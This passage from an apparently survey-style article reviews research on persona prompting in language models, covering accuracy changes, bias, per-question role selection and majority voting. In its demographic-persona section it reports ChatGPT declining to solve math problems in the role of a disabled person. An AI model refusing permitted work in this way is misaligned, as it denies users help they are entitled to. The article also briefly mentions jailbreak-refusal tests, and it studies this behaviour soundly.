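- **Instruction:** the prompt adds that the answer should reflect the persona's knowledge and that attributes unrelated to the task should not affect it.
- **Refine:** the model first answers with no persona, then revises its answer in the role.
- **Both together.**

Across all nine models, these methods reduced the advantage of expert personas and did not improve robustness. They did improve it on the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where expert personas still did no harm. The refining methods also made personas less faithful to their supposed knowledge, presumably because the model had already committed to an answer. A user who only wants a correct answer could stop at that first answer and leave the persona out.

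### Roles that describe a group of people

Early chat models often treated a persona's disability, religion or race as a sign of ability, though these details should be as uninformative as a name or a color. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models with 19 such personas on 24 sets of questions, from mathematics to law and ethics. Most of their analysis concerns the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the version on which Kong and colleagues had reported gains from a math teacher persona.

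When asked directly, ChatGPT denied that disability affects mathematical ability. But in the role of a physically disabled person, it often declined to solve problems because of the disability. Its accuracy was on average 33% lower than in the role of an able-bodied person, a relative drop equivalent to a fall from 60% to 40%. Refusals made up 58% of its errors in the disabled role, and the rest were ordinary mistakes with no sign of a stereotype. In the role of a religious person, its accuracy on college chemistry was 69% lower than in the role of "a Human".

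The prompts encouraged some of this loss, since one of the three versions told ChatGPT to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". But the "Human" persona used the same wording and scored no differently from no role at all, so the loss came from the group named in the prompt. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions barely helped. GPT-4-Turbo, the newest model in the study, was the least affected, but 42% of the personas still lowered its score on at least one set of questions.

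Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, later ran a narrower test on eight open models. Each answered 1,000 multiple-choice versions of grade-school word problems. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful American assistant", with an instruction to embody that identity, and the researchers inserted one demographic word at a time. These are the numbers of right answers out of 1,000 for five of the models:

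| Model | Baseline | Worst of 21 personas | Best of 21 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 165 (physically disabled) | 307 (straight) |
| Mistral-7B | 258 | 207 (Pacific Islander) | 267 (male) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 356 | 351 (straight) | 374 (Asian) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 602 | 590 (Pacific Islander) | 606 (female, male) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 597 | 584 (gay) | 599 (male, non-binary) |

The 2023 result still appears on the smallest Llama model, which gave 45% fewer correct answers with the physically disabled persona than at baseline. With the same persona, the two 70-billion-parameter models each came within one correct answer of their baseline.

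Yin and Huang also included a control that most persona studies lack, replacing the demographic words with random strings of characters to measure how much a meaningless change to the prompt affects the score. On four models, including Llama-3.3-70B, the real words changed the score significantly more than the random strings did. On the other four they did not, so the differences between personas may only reflect sensitivity to wording. The test covers only arithmetic, so it can't show whether the losses in chemistry or history have also shrunk in larger models.

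In 2024, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested 192 personas on seven models and found that giving a model the identity of a demographic group reduced its bias against that group but made its answers less accurate. A persona can also affect a model's conclusions on contested topics. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues describe models that reason toward conclusions that suit the identity in the prompt.

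### Recalling facts and writing answers

So far the tasks all have one right answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, compared such tasks with open-ended ones. They used six open models of modest size and wrote 12 personas, each in three lengths. The shortest was a label such as "You are a mathematician", and the longest was a description of about 150 tokens. They measured three things:

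- **Knowledge:** accuracy on all 14,042 MMLU questions.
- **Writing and problem solving:** marks from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, with another language model as the judge.
- **Safety:** the share of harmful requests that the model refused.

On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, expert personas raised scores for writing, role play, reasoning (+0.40), extracting information from text (+0.65) and science (+0.60). They lowered scores for coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). A long "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of 79 jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%, a difference of 14 prompts. The safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless ones.

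Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona helps with what a model learns late in training, such as tone, format and refusing, and hurts the recall of facts learned earlier. The headline figures match those of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the results for the others are less tidy. This table compares each model's default prompt with a persona chosen to suit the category:

| Model | MMLU, default | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, default | MT-Bench, expert | Refusals, default | Refusals, expert |
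|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

MMLU scores fell on every model, and refusals rose on the three models that already refused some requests. The gains on open-ended tasks are much less certain. On Mistral-7B, expert personas lowered scores in all eight categories, including writing and role play. Each category has only ten requests, and the standard errors on Qwen2.5-7B without a role range from 0.2 to 0.6, so many of the changes could be due to chance.

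For two of the four MMLU subject areas, the social sciences and "other", Hu and colleagues had no expert persona and used a description of a helpful assistant instead. In their detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, the whole loss is in those two areas, and the expert personas in science and the humanities score exactly the same as the baseline, although their summary chart shows losses in all four. With the helpful assistant prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social sciences, down from 77.3% and below the 25% expected from guessing. A drop that large probably means something went wrong with the prompt or the scoring. These scores are also sensitive to small changes, as emptying Llama's system prompt alone lowered its score by 4.4 points.

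The scoring method may account for some of the difference from other studies. Hu and colleagues showed the models five worked examples, then compared the probabilities they gave to the letters A, B, C and D for each MMLU question, without letting them write an answer. This rules out unreadable answers but also prevents the model from working through the question before answering. Using a different set-up, Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly changed the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B, the same model behind the headline figures. Basil and colleagues let larger models write before choosing, as did Kassis, and they too mostly found no reliable change.

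### Length, placement and training

Longer personas had larger effects than short ones, both good and bad. They lowered MMLU scores more and raised scores on extraction, science and refusals more. On the jailbreak prompts, the one-line safety monitor persona raised refusals by 8.9 points, and the full description raised them by 17.7.

On Llama, which Hu and colleagues rank as the model most thoroughly trained to obey system prompts, a persona helped more and hurt less in the system prompt than in the user message. On Qwen and Mixtral, placement made little difference. Hu and colleagues also report that models with more system-prompt training reacted more strongly to personas overall, with larger losses on MMLU and larger gains in refusals.

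Two of the six models, a small Qwen and a small Llama, are "reasoning-distilled", meaning they were trained to imitate the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Almost any persona, even one unrelated to the task, improved their average marks for reasoning, coding and science. For example, the coding mark of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 5.10 to 6.33 with the average persona and to 6.55 with the coding expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt sets off the kind of reasoning these models practiced in training, which was mostly about those three subjects.

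The gains are limited. The 5.10 score has a standard error of 1.2, about as large as the gain in that score. Writing scores fell, and the average over all eight categories rose by about a quarter of a point on one model and not at all on the other. The same personas lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MMLU score by more than 17 points.

### A gate that turns the persona off

Since a persona seemed to help with some requests and hurt others, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that applies one only when a small classifier predicts a benefit. Building it takes several steps, all of which use only the model itself:

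1. The model writes requests that suit each of the 12 personas and answers each one twice, with and without the persona.
2. It compares the two answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
3. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning answers without any persona in the prompt.
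4. They train a gate on the record of wins and losses. It reads the model's internal representation of a new request and gives a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5 or above, the adapter switches on, and otherwise the original model answers.

The double comparison replaced a simpler method, in which the model scored each answer separately and favored long ones. Under that method, Mistral's answers in the mathematician persona won 68% of the time, although the outside judge's scores for them had fallen from 9.05 to 6.10.

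On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of harmful requests. The MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, which was almost guaranteed because the adapter stayed off for 94% of the questions. Refusals rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, and the MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The gate is a weak classifier. It matched the model's own verdicts 68.8% of the time, compared with 53% for a gate that never switches on. For the two reasoning-distilled models, it sent at least 97% of requests to the original model.

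### Deeper answers that are harder to read

An overall mark for an open-ended answer can conceal a trade. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them. Four of the qualities and the overall average were:

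| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| One-line expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Expert prompt picked from a library of 38 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The one-line expert prompt raised depth scores by about 0.18 and lowered clarity scores by the same amount, so the average hardly changed. The library's role prompts produced longer answers with more caveats and technical terms.

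Whether the role prompt helped depended on the question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the library prompt averaged 4.40 and no role averaged 4.38. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the library prompt averaged 4.32 and no role averaged 4.44. The role scored higher in medicine and psychology, and no role scored higher in the other four fields. These differences are all small and rest on one answering model, invented questions and a judge that may mistake jargon for depth.

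### Real role requests, with and without the role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real conversations in which users had assigned a chatbot a role and made two versions of each request, identical except for the role. For example, in one version the user asks for a framework and Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, and in the other the user asks for the same thing "as a data scientist". Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered about 1,340 such pairs, and a simulated user kept most of the conversations going for five turns.

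Both versions also included the same one to three constraints that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. An answer passed only if it met every constraint. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored expert depth and other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Model | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, role | Expert depth, no role | Expert depth, role |
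|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

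The sepsis example illustrates the extra depth. The answer was a generic recipe for a prediction model until the role was added. It then addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and included a warning that the usual heavy use of fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Adding the role raised the depth score from 1.0 to 4.2.

The role made answers longer, and longer answers look more expert, so Ji and colleagues also compared pairs of similar length from the Qwen models. The gain in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.46. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on individual checklist items about as often as they agreed with one another. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On 200 pairs from the largest Qwen model, the gain in depth was 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge and 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. All the judges, however, rated plans, code and documents as more complete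 with the role, by about half a point.

The role also led models to include more unsupported specifics, such as statistics and institutions that appear nowhere in the conversation. This effect was small and disappeared after adjusting for length, since longer answers have more room for invented details.

The drop in how well models followed constraints is the firmest result, because a program scored the answers and their length did not explain the drop. The largest losses were on constraints that govern the whole text, such as forbidden words and length limits, while losses on titles and section labels were smaller. Oddly, the eight models scored between 75% and 89% without a role, but all fell to between 52% and 60% with one, whatever their size or maker. Roles may affect every model in much the same way, but the same pattern would appear if something in the role versions of the prompts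 made certain constraints hard to satisfy.

### Why a role might change answers

Kong and colleagues proposed that a role triggers step-by-step reasoning. This is a plausible explanation for 2023 models, but they inferred it from where the gains were largest and did not test it separately. If it is correct, roles should help little in models that already reason before every answer, which fits Basil and colleagues' results on such models.

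Hu and colleagues suggest that personas lower MMLU scores by putting the model into a mode of following instructions, at the expense of recalling facts. This is a conjecture, since they measured scores and did not examine the models' internal workings. It fits the falling MMLU scores and rising refusals, but not Mistral's losses on writing and role play. Ji and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for this explanation, because a model in a more obedient mode should be better at keeping to word limits and avoiding forbidden words, and all eight models were worse at this when given a role. The two findings are compatible if a role is one more instruction that competes with the others in the prompt. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest that an expert's expansive style interferes with the constraints, but they did not test this by varying the style alone.

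A third explanation is that the model responds to the additional text and the role's meaning hardly matters. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains of their reasoning-distilled models to this because an unrelated persona worked about as well as an expert. However, they did not test neutral text of the same length, and their long personas also contain advice, such as to double-check every calculation, so the effects of length and content can't be separated. Kassis's experiment included long control texts, and the matching profile did no better than these. That supports the view that specific expertise adds nothing, although no version raised accuracy much.

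The meaning of a persona does have some influence, though. On half of Yin and Huang's models, random strings changed scores less than real demographic words did. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain looked for the cause inside a model by copying internal signals from a run with one prompt into a run with another, to see which signals change the answer. They found that early layers turn the persona's words into a representation of their meaning, which attention components in the middle layers use to shape the output. This shows one way a role can affect an answer, but not that it improves the answer.

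Zheng and colleagues tested whether the role's wording could explain why some roles do better than others. They compared each role's accuracy with three properties of its prompt:

- **Word frequency:** how often the role's name appears in books. The correlation with accuracy was weak on every model. The strongest was −0.23, on Qwen2.5-7B, where more common words went with slightly lower accuracy.
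- **Similarity:** how close the role sentence is in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate language model. This was the best predictor of the three, with a correlation of 0.39 on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Qwen2.5-72B the correlation was −0.02.
- **Perplexity:** how surprising the whole prompt is to the model. Less surprising prompts did better on Flan-T5 and Mistral and worse on Llama and Qwen.

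A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variance between roles. When Zheng and colleagues pooled the models in one regression, common words, similar prompts and low perplexity were each associated with higher accuracy. But these links are weak and their signs change from one model to the next, so a user can't rely on any of the three to choose a role.

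## Choosing a persona for each question

Even when no single role beats the no-role baseline overall, choosing a role for each question might improve accuracy. If different roles help on different questions, a system that always chose the right one would beat every fixed role.

### Flat averages and changed answers

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, compared a model's answers with and without a role, question by question. Converted from percentages to numbers of questions, three of their tests came out like this:

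| | AQuA-RAT (algebra) | Tracking a coin | Tracking swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 95 | 367 | 167 |
| Right only with the role | 40 | 20 | 136 |
| Right only without the role | 35 | 90 | 97 |
| Wrong both times | 84 | 23 | 350 |

Adding the role raised the number of correct answers on AQuA-RAT by five out of 254, about two percentage points. But 75 answers, nearly a third, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A method that picked the right answer whenever either one was right would have scored 67%, compared with 51% without the role and 53% with it.

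Some of these changes would happen without any role. If a model gets a question right with probability p on every attempt, the chance that one attempt fails and the next succeeds is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. If half the questions on a test have p = 0.8 and the other half have p = 0.2, the model scores 50%, and between two runs of the same prompt, 16% of the answers go from wrong to right and 16% from right to wrong. The AQuA-RAT figures are similar, at 15.7% and 13.8%. But the coin test's split of 20 against 90 is far too uneven to be luck, so the role lowered accuracy there.

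Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, measured how many answers change when the persona stays the same. They gave five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas, in each of 48 settings that combined four phrasings of the persona, four phrasings of the question and three temperatures. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by only about one point on average between two settings. Yet of the questions it got right in at least one setting, it got only 42% right in all 48. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 22%. This measure is strict, since one wrong answer in 48 excludes a question, but it shows that many answers can change even when the persona is fixed and average accuracy is steady. The phrasing of the question mattered most and temperature least, while the kind of persona made little difference.

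### A search through 162 roles

Zheng and colleagues tried to find a good role for each question automatically. They took the largest model they had from each of their four families and divided their 2,410 MMLU questions into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They then compared seven ways of choosing among the 162 roles:

| Method | Role it picks |
|---|---|
| Random | Any of the 162 |
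| Best role | The one that scored highest on the training questions |
| Best in-domain role | The highest scorer in training from the question's own field |
| Text similarity | The one whose prompt is closest in meaning to the question |
| Domain classifier | The best role in training for the field that a small language model predicts |
| Role classifier | One that a small language model predicts will suit the question |
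| Oracle selection | The best one for that test question, chosen with the right answer in hand |

Oracle selection scored significantly higher than using no role, and far higher than the practical methods. Most of the practical methods did only marginally better than a random role, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Since a typical role does no better than no role, matching a random role is little improvement over using none.

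The domain classifier named the right field for 78.1% of the test questions, compared with 5.2% for random guessing. It still failed as a way to choose personas because matching the role to the question's field barely raises accuracy.

The role classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of right picks it found, was 0.34 for Flan-T5, 0.39 for Mistral-7B, 0.71 for Llama-3-70B and 0.77 for Qwen2.5-72B. The two higher scores did not lead to better answers, and they may reflect easy questions. If the classifier's task was to mark every role that leads to a right answer, a high F1 is easy to get on a strong model. For example, when a model answers 70% of questions correctly regardless of role, a classifier that approves every role scores about 0.82.

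Zheng and colleagues conclude that the effect of a role may be largely random. Their oracle result seems to conflict with this, since it suggests that many questions have a right role that only needs to be found.

### Why an oracle gains so much

An oracle needs only one success per question, so it profits from every lucky answer. Suppose that roles do nothing except reshuffle luck, and that a model gets a hard question right 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 162 independent tries succeeds is

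$$1 - 0.95^{162} \approx 99.98\%$$

The oracle would count this question as solved, and the credit would go to whichever role happened to be in use. The number of tries matters a great deal:

| Chance of a right answer per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 162 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 80.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.98% |
| 25% | 25% | 94.4% | almost 100% |

The last row is for a four-option question on which the model guesses at random. On a test made up of such questions, the model would score 25%, and an oracle that picked the best of 162 independent guesses for each question would raise the score to nearly 100%.

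Different roles tend to get the same questions right. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on each question was very similar across roles for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and less so for Flan-T5. Many questions are easy enough, or hard enough, that the role makes no difference. If 162 roles behave like ten independent tries, a question the model answers correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of counting as solved because at least one role gets it right. That is still eight times the model's true accuracy on the question, so correlation reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

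A fair control would also give the no-role prompt 162 attempts at each question and let the oracle pick the best answer. At a temperature above zero, these can be reruns of the same prompt. Near zero, reruns barely differ, so the control needs 162 rewordings that keep the meaning, such as changes in punctuation or a different phrase for "choose an option". The value of the roles is then the difference in accuracy between the two oracles. Zheng and colleagues compared their oracle only with a single no-role prompt, so we can't tell from their figure how much of the gain comes from the roles and how much from trying many times.

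Oracles also do well when there are no roles to choose from. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) compares several ways of picking one answer from many runs of Llama-3.1-8B on five datasets, and the oracle far outperforms every practical method. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the share of problems that at least one run solves grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, but a larger pool does not ensure that anyone can pick out the right answer.

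The closest parallel to the persona search is *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), which ran one unchanged prompt 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question. For each question, an oracle chose how many runs, from one to 64, should enter a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 34.2% to 48.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 44.0% for Llama-3-8B. Two practical rules, one based on how much the first few runs agreed and one on the model's uncertainty about each word, ended within 0.2 points of voting over all 64 runs. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when choosing personas, with a large gain for the oracle and almost none for the practical methods.

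Bahuguna also tested how much of the oracle's gain was luck, using half of the runs to choose the setting for each question and the other half to score it. The oracle's accuracy fell by 2.2 points on Qwen and 2.6 on Llama. Allowing for the larger votes that this test could not cover, Bahuguna estimates the remaining gain at 10 to 14 points, though achieving it would still require an answer key. The same split would work for personas, because only a role that suits the question should keep its advantage in new runs.

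### Answering twice and judging the answers

Instead of predicting the best role, a system can answer with and without one and then decide which answer to keep. Kim and colleagues call their version Jekyll & Hyde. It uses one model throughout:

1. The model reads the question and names a job suited to solving it, such as "accountant" for a question about sharing profits.
2. It answers the question twice, once after "You are a" and the job title, and once with no role.
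3. If the answers agree, the system returns that answer.
4. If they differ, the model acts as a judge. It sees both solutions and picks the better one, then does so again with their order reversed, because judges tend to favor a position.
5. If the two verdicts agree, the chosen answer stands. Otherwise the judging repeats, up to five attempts, after which the system gives no answer. This happened on at most about 3% of the questions in any test.

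When the answers agree, this takes three calls to the model, and each round of judging adds two. The researchers counted an average of between 3.8 and 5.0 calls per question.

In the version that Kim and colleagues published in December 2025, they tested the system on the same twelve tests of arithmetic, common sense and puzzles that Kong and colleagues had used in 2023. Averaged over the twelve, the percentages of right answers were:

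| Model | No role | One fixed role per test | Role picked for each question | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.6 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 80.3 |

Jekyll & Hyde's headline gain of 9.98 points is measured against GPT-4 with no role. More than six of those points come from a single test, joining the last letters of several words, on which GPT-4 scored 19.8% without a role, 92.8% with a role alone and 93.0% with the full system. Across the twelve tests, judging between two answers scored 1.5 to 1.9 points higher than using the role answer alone.

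The table also shows that letting the model name a job for each question, by itself, beat using one fixed role per test by an average of less than a point on all three models. On GPT-4, the difference varied widely between tests, with the custom role scoring 13 points higher on tracking swapped objects and 9 points lower on tracking a coin.

The judge achieved only part of the accuracy gain possible from choosing between the two answers. On AQuA-RAT with GPT-4, the role answer alone scored 74.8%, and an oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either was correct would have scored 81.1%. Jekyll & Hyde scored 76.9%, about a third of the possible gain. With Llama 3 8B, the judge achieved about a sixth.

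### The comparison with plain resampling

Jekyll & Hyde makes four or five calls per question, so the fair question is whether the same number of ordinary attempts would do as well. Kim and colleagues tested this on two of the twelve tests, with a majority vote over repeated answers. The 2024 version of the paper includes results for all three models:

| Model and test | Vote, no role | Vote, with role | Jekyll & Hyde |
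|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AQuA-RAT | 70.9 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4, swapped objects | 46.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AQuA-RAT | 66.1 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, swapped objects | 34.0 | 33.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, AQuA-RAT | 60.6 | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, swapped objects | 49.9 | 47.1 | 48.6 |

Jekyll & Hyde was more accurate than voting over no-role answers on both OpenAI models but less accurate on Llama, where it trailed by more than six points on AQuA-RAT. Voting raised Llama's accuracy on that benchmark from 47.4% to 60.6%, a far larger gain than the role and the judge produced together. The published version of the paper leaves out the two Llama rows and concludes that running a model several times does not necessarily improve its reasoning.

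The vote with a role was also weaker than it needed to be, because the researchers used three of its six calls to name a job again for each answer. That left only three answers in the vote, whereas naming the job once would have left room for five.

The experiment lacks a control in which the same judge compares two no-role answers. The judge is instructed to solve the question itself before comparing the two solutions, so every round of judging adds new attempts at the questions on which the first two answers disagreed. These extra attempts could help whether or not either answer came from a role. Without that control, the 1.5 to 1.9 points could come from the variety that roles bring or from having a judge choose between two answers.

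### Switching between role and no role within an answer

*Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) chooses whether to use a persona at each step of an answer. The model writes the next step twice, once with a role conversation in front of the question and once without. At every word, the system measures the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. It keeps the step with the larger average gap and repeats this until the answer is complete. The method needs no judge, but it roughly doubles the text that the model generates, and it works only where the system can see the model's probabilities. PRISM, the gate that Hu and colleagues built, avoids the extra generation by deciding before the model answers.

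Averaged over five tests, Persona Switch beat the best single method by 3.1 points on Gemma-2-2B, 5.1 on Llama-3.2-3B and 4.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Picking between the two steps at random also beat the best single method by about one point on both Llama models, so mixing them helped a little even without a sensible rule for choosing.

Unlike the earlier system, this one had a direct test of whether the role matters. On Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers replaced the role version of each step with a second no-role version, sampled at random from the model's likelier words:

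| What competes with the ordinary no-role step | AQuA-RAT | Joining last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary answer) | 40.9 | 65.4 |
| Role, full conversation | 44.9 | 72.8 |
| Role, single message | 42.9 | 69.8 |
| No role, best of three sampling methods | 44.5 | 69.8 |
| No role, the other two sampling methods | 38.6 and 40.2 | 64.4 and 66.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that roles add something that random sampling does not, because the full role conversation beat all three sampling methods. It beat the best of them by one question out of 254 on AQuA-RAT and by 15 out of 500 on the letter task. They had also picked the full conversation from three wordings because it scored highest on these same two tests. The single-message role did worse than the best sampling method on AQuA-RAT and equally well on the letter task. The researchers did not compare Persona Switch with a majority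 vote over several complete answers.

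## Why combining several answers can beat asking once

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a plain vote over repeated answers helped Llama 3 8B more on AQuA-RAT than Jekyll & Hyde did. On other models and tests, the same kind of vote has almost no effect and can lower the score. The arithmetic of voting explains these differences and shows what a second prompt must add to be useful.

### Condorcet's result

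Suppose a question has two options and each vote has the same chance p of being right, whatever the other votes were. With an odd number of votes N, the majority is right when more than half the votes are right. The chance that one particular set of k votes is right and the rest are wrong is p^k(1 − p)^(N−k), and there are "N choose k" such sets. Adding up every k above one half gives the chance that the majority is right:

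$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

For five votes and p = 0.7, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. They add up to 0.837, so majority voting raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Adding voters pushes the majority's chance of being right toward 100% if p is above one half, and toward zero if p is below one half. In the second case, a single voter does best. With p = 0.3, for example, a majority of five voters is right only 16.3% of the time. When p is just above one half, adding voters improves accuracy slowly. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable solvers, estimates that a solver with p = 0.55 needs about 1,400 votes to reduce the error rate to one in a thousand.

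Accurate, independent advisers often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. A narrow margin is still a reason for caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

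In all these calculations, p is the chance of a right answer to one particular question. Sasahara and colleagues warn that this is not the same as a model's average score on a benchmark.

### Winning with less than half the votes

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins a large vote if the model gives it more often than any other single answer, even if that is less than half the time. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With enough votes, the right answer wins. If the other 60% all went to one wrong answer, the right answer would lose.

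Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show that a vote's accuracy depends heavily on whether the wrong answers agree. In their example, eight of 20 stored answers to a question are correct, and a vote uses nine of the 20 drawn at random. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the vote is right 20.5% of the time, because the correct answer needs five of the nine votes. If the 12 wrong answers are all different, it is right 97.8% of the time, because two correct votes are enough to win. A record of only which answers were right or wrong would be identical in both cases.

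Self-consistency relies on this scatter. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 sampled answers per question, the method raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA-RAT. The baseline was a single answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word.

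*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier" because it makes the model's most likely answer (the mode) win more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) explains that accuracy therefore settles at a fixed value as the number of votes grows. That value is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

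Newer models are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing their weights. On all five tests and for both model sizes, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. But reasoning also made the models right more often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the answers correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on the mathematics problems in either mode.

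On some tests, voting barely helps the strongest models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from five runs per question on the American law school admission test. On the official test, the frontier models gave the same answer in all five runs to 92–97% of questions, and they repeated their few errors every time. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and spoiled none. The small models gave the same answer every time on only 35–45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points. For one of them, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

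### Three tests with the same average

Condorcet's formula applies to one question at a time, but a test contains easy and hard questions. A model that answers each question once scores 70% on each of these three invented tests with two-option questions.

| Chance of a right answer | One answer | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 70% | 83.7% | 100% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.5 on the other half | 70% | 74.6% | 75% |
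| 0.95 on 60% of the questions, 0.325 on the other 40% | 70% | 67.8% | 60% |

A majority vote over five answers raises a 0.9 chance of a correct answer to 0.991 but leaves a 0.5 chance unchanged, so the middle test gains only 4.6 points. On the last test, voting raises the chance on easy questions from 0.95 to 0.999, a small gain because 0.95 is already close to 1, and lowers the chance on hard questions from 0.325 to 0.198. The loss on the hard questions outweighs the gain on the easy ones, so voting does worse than asking once.

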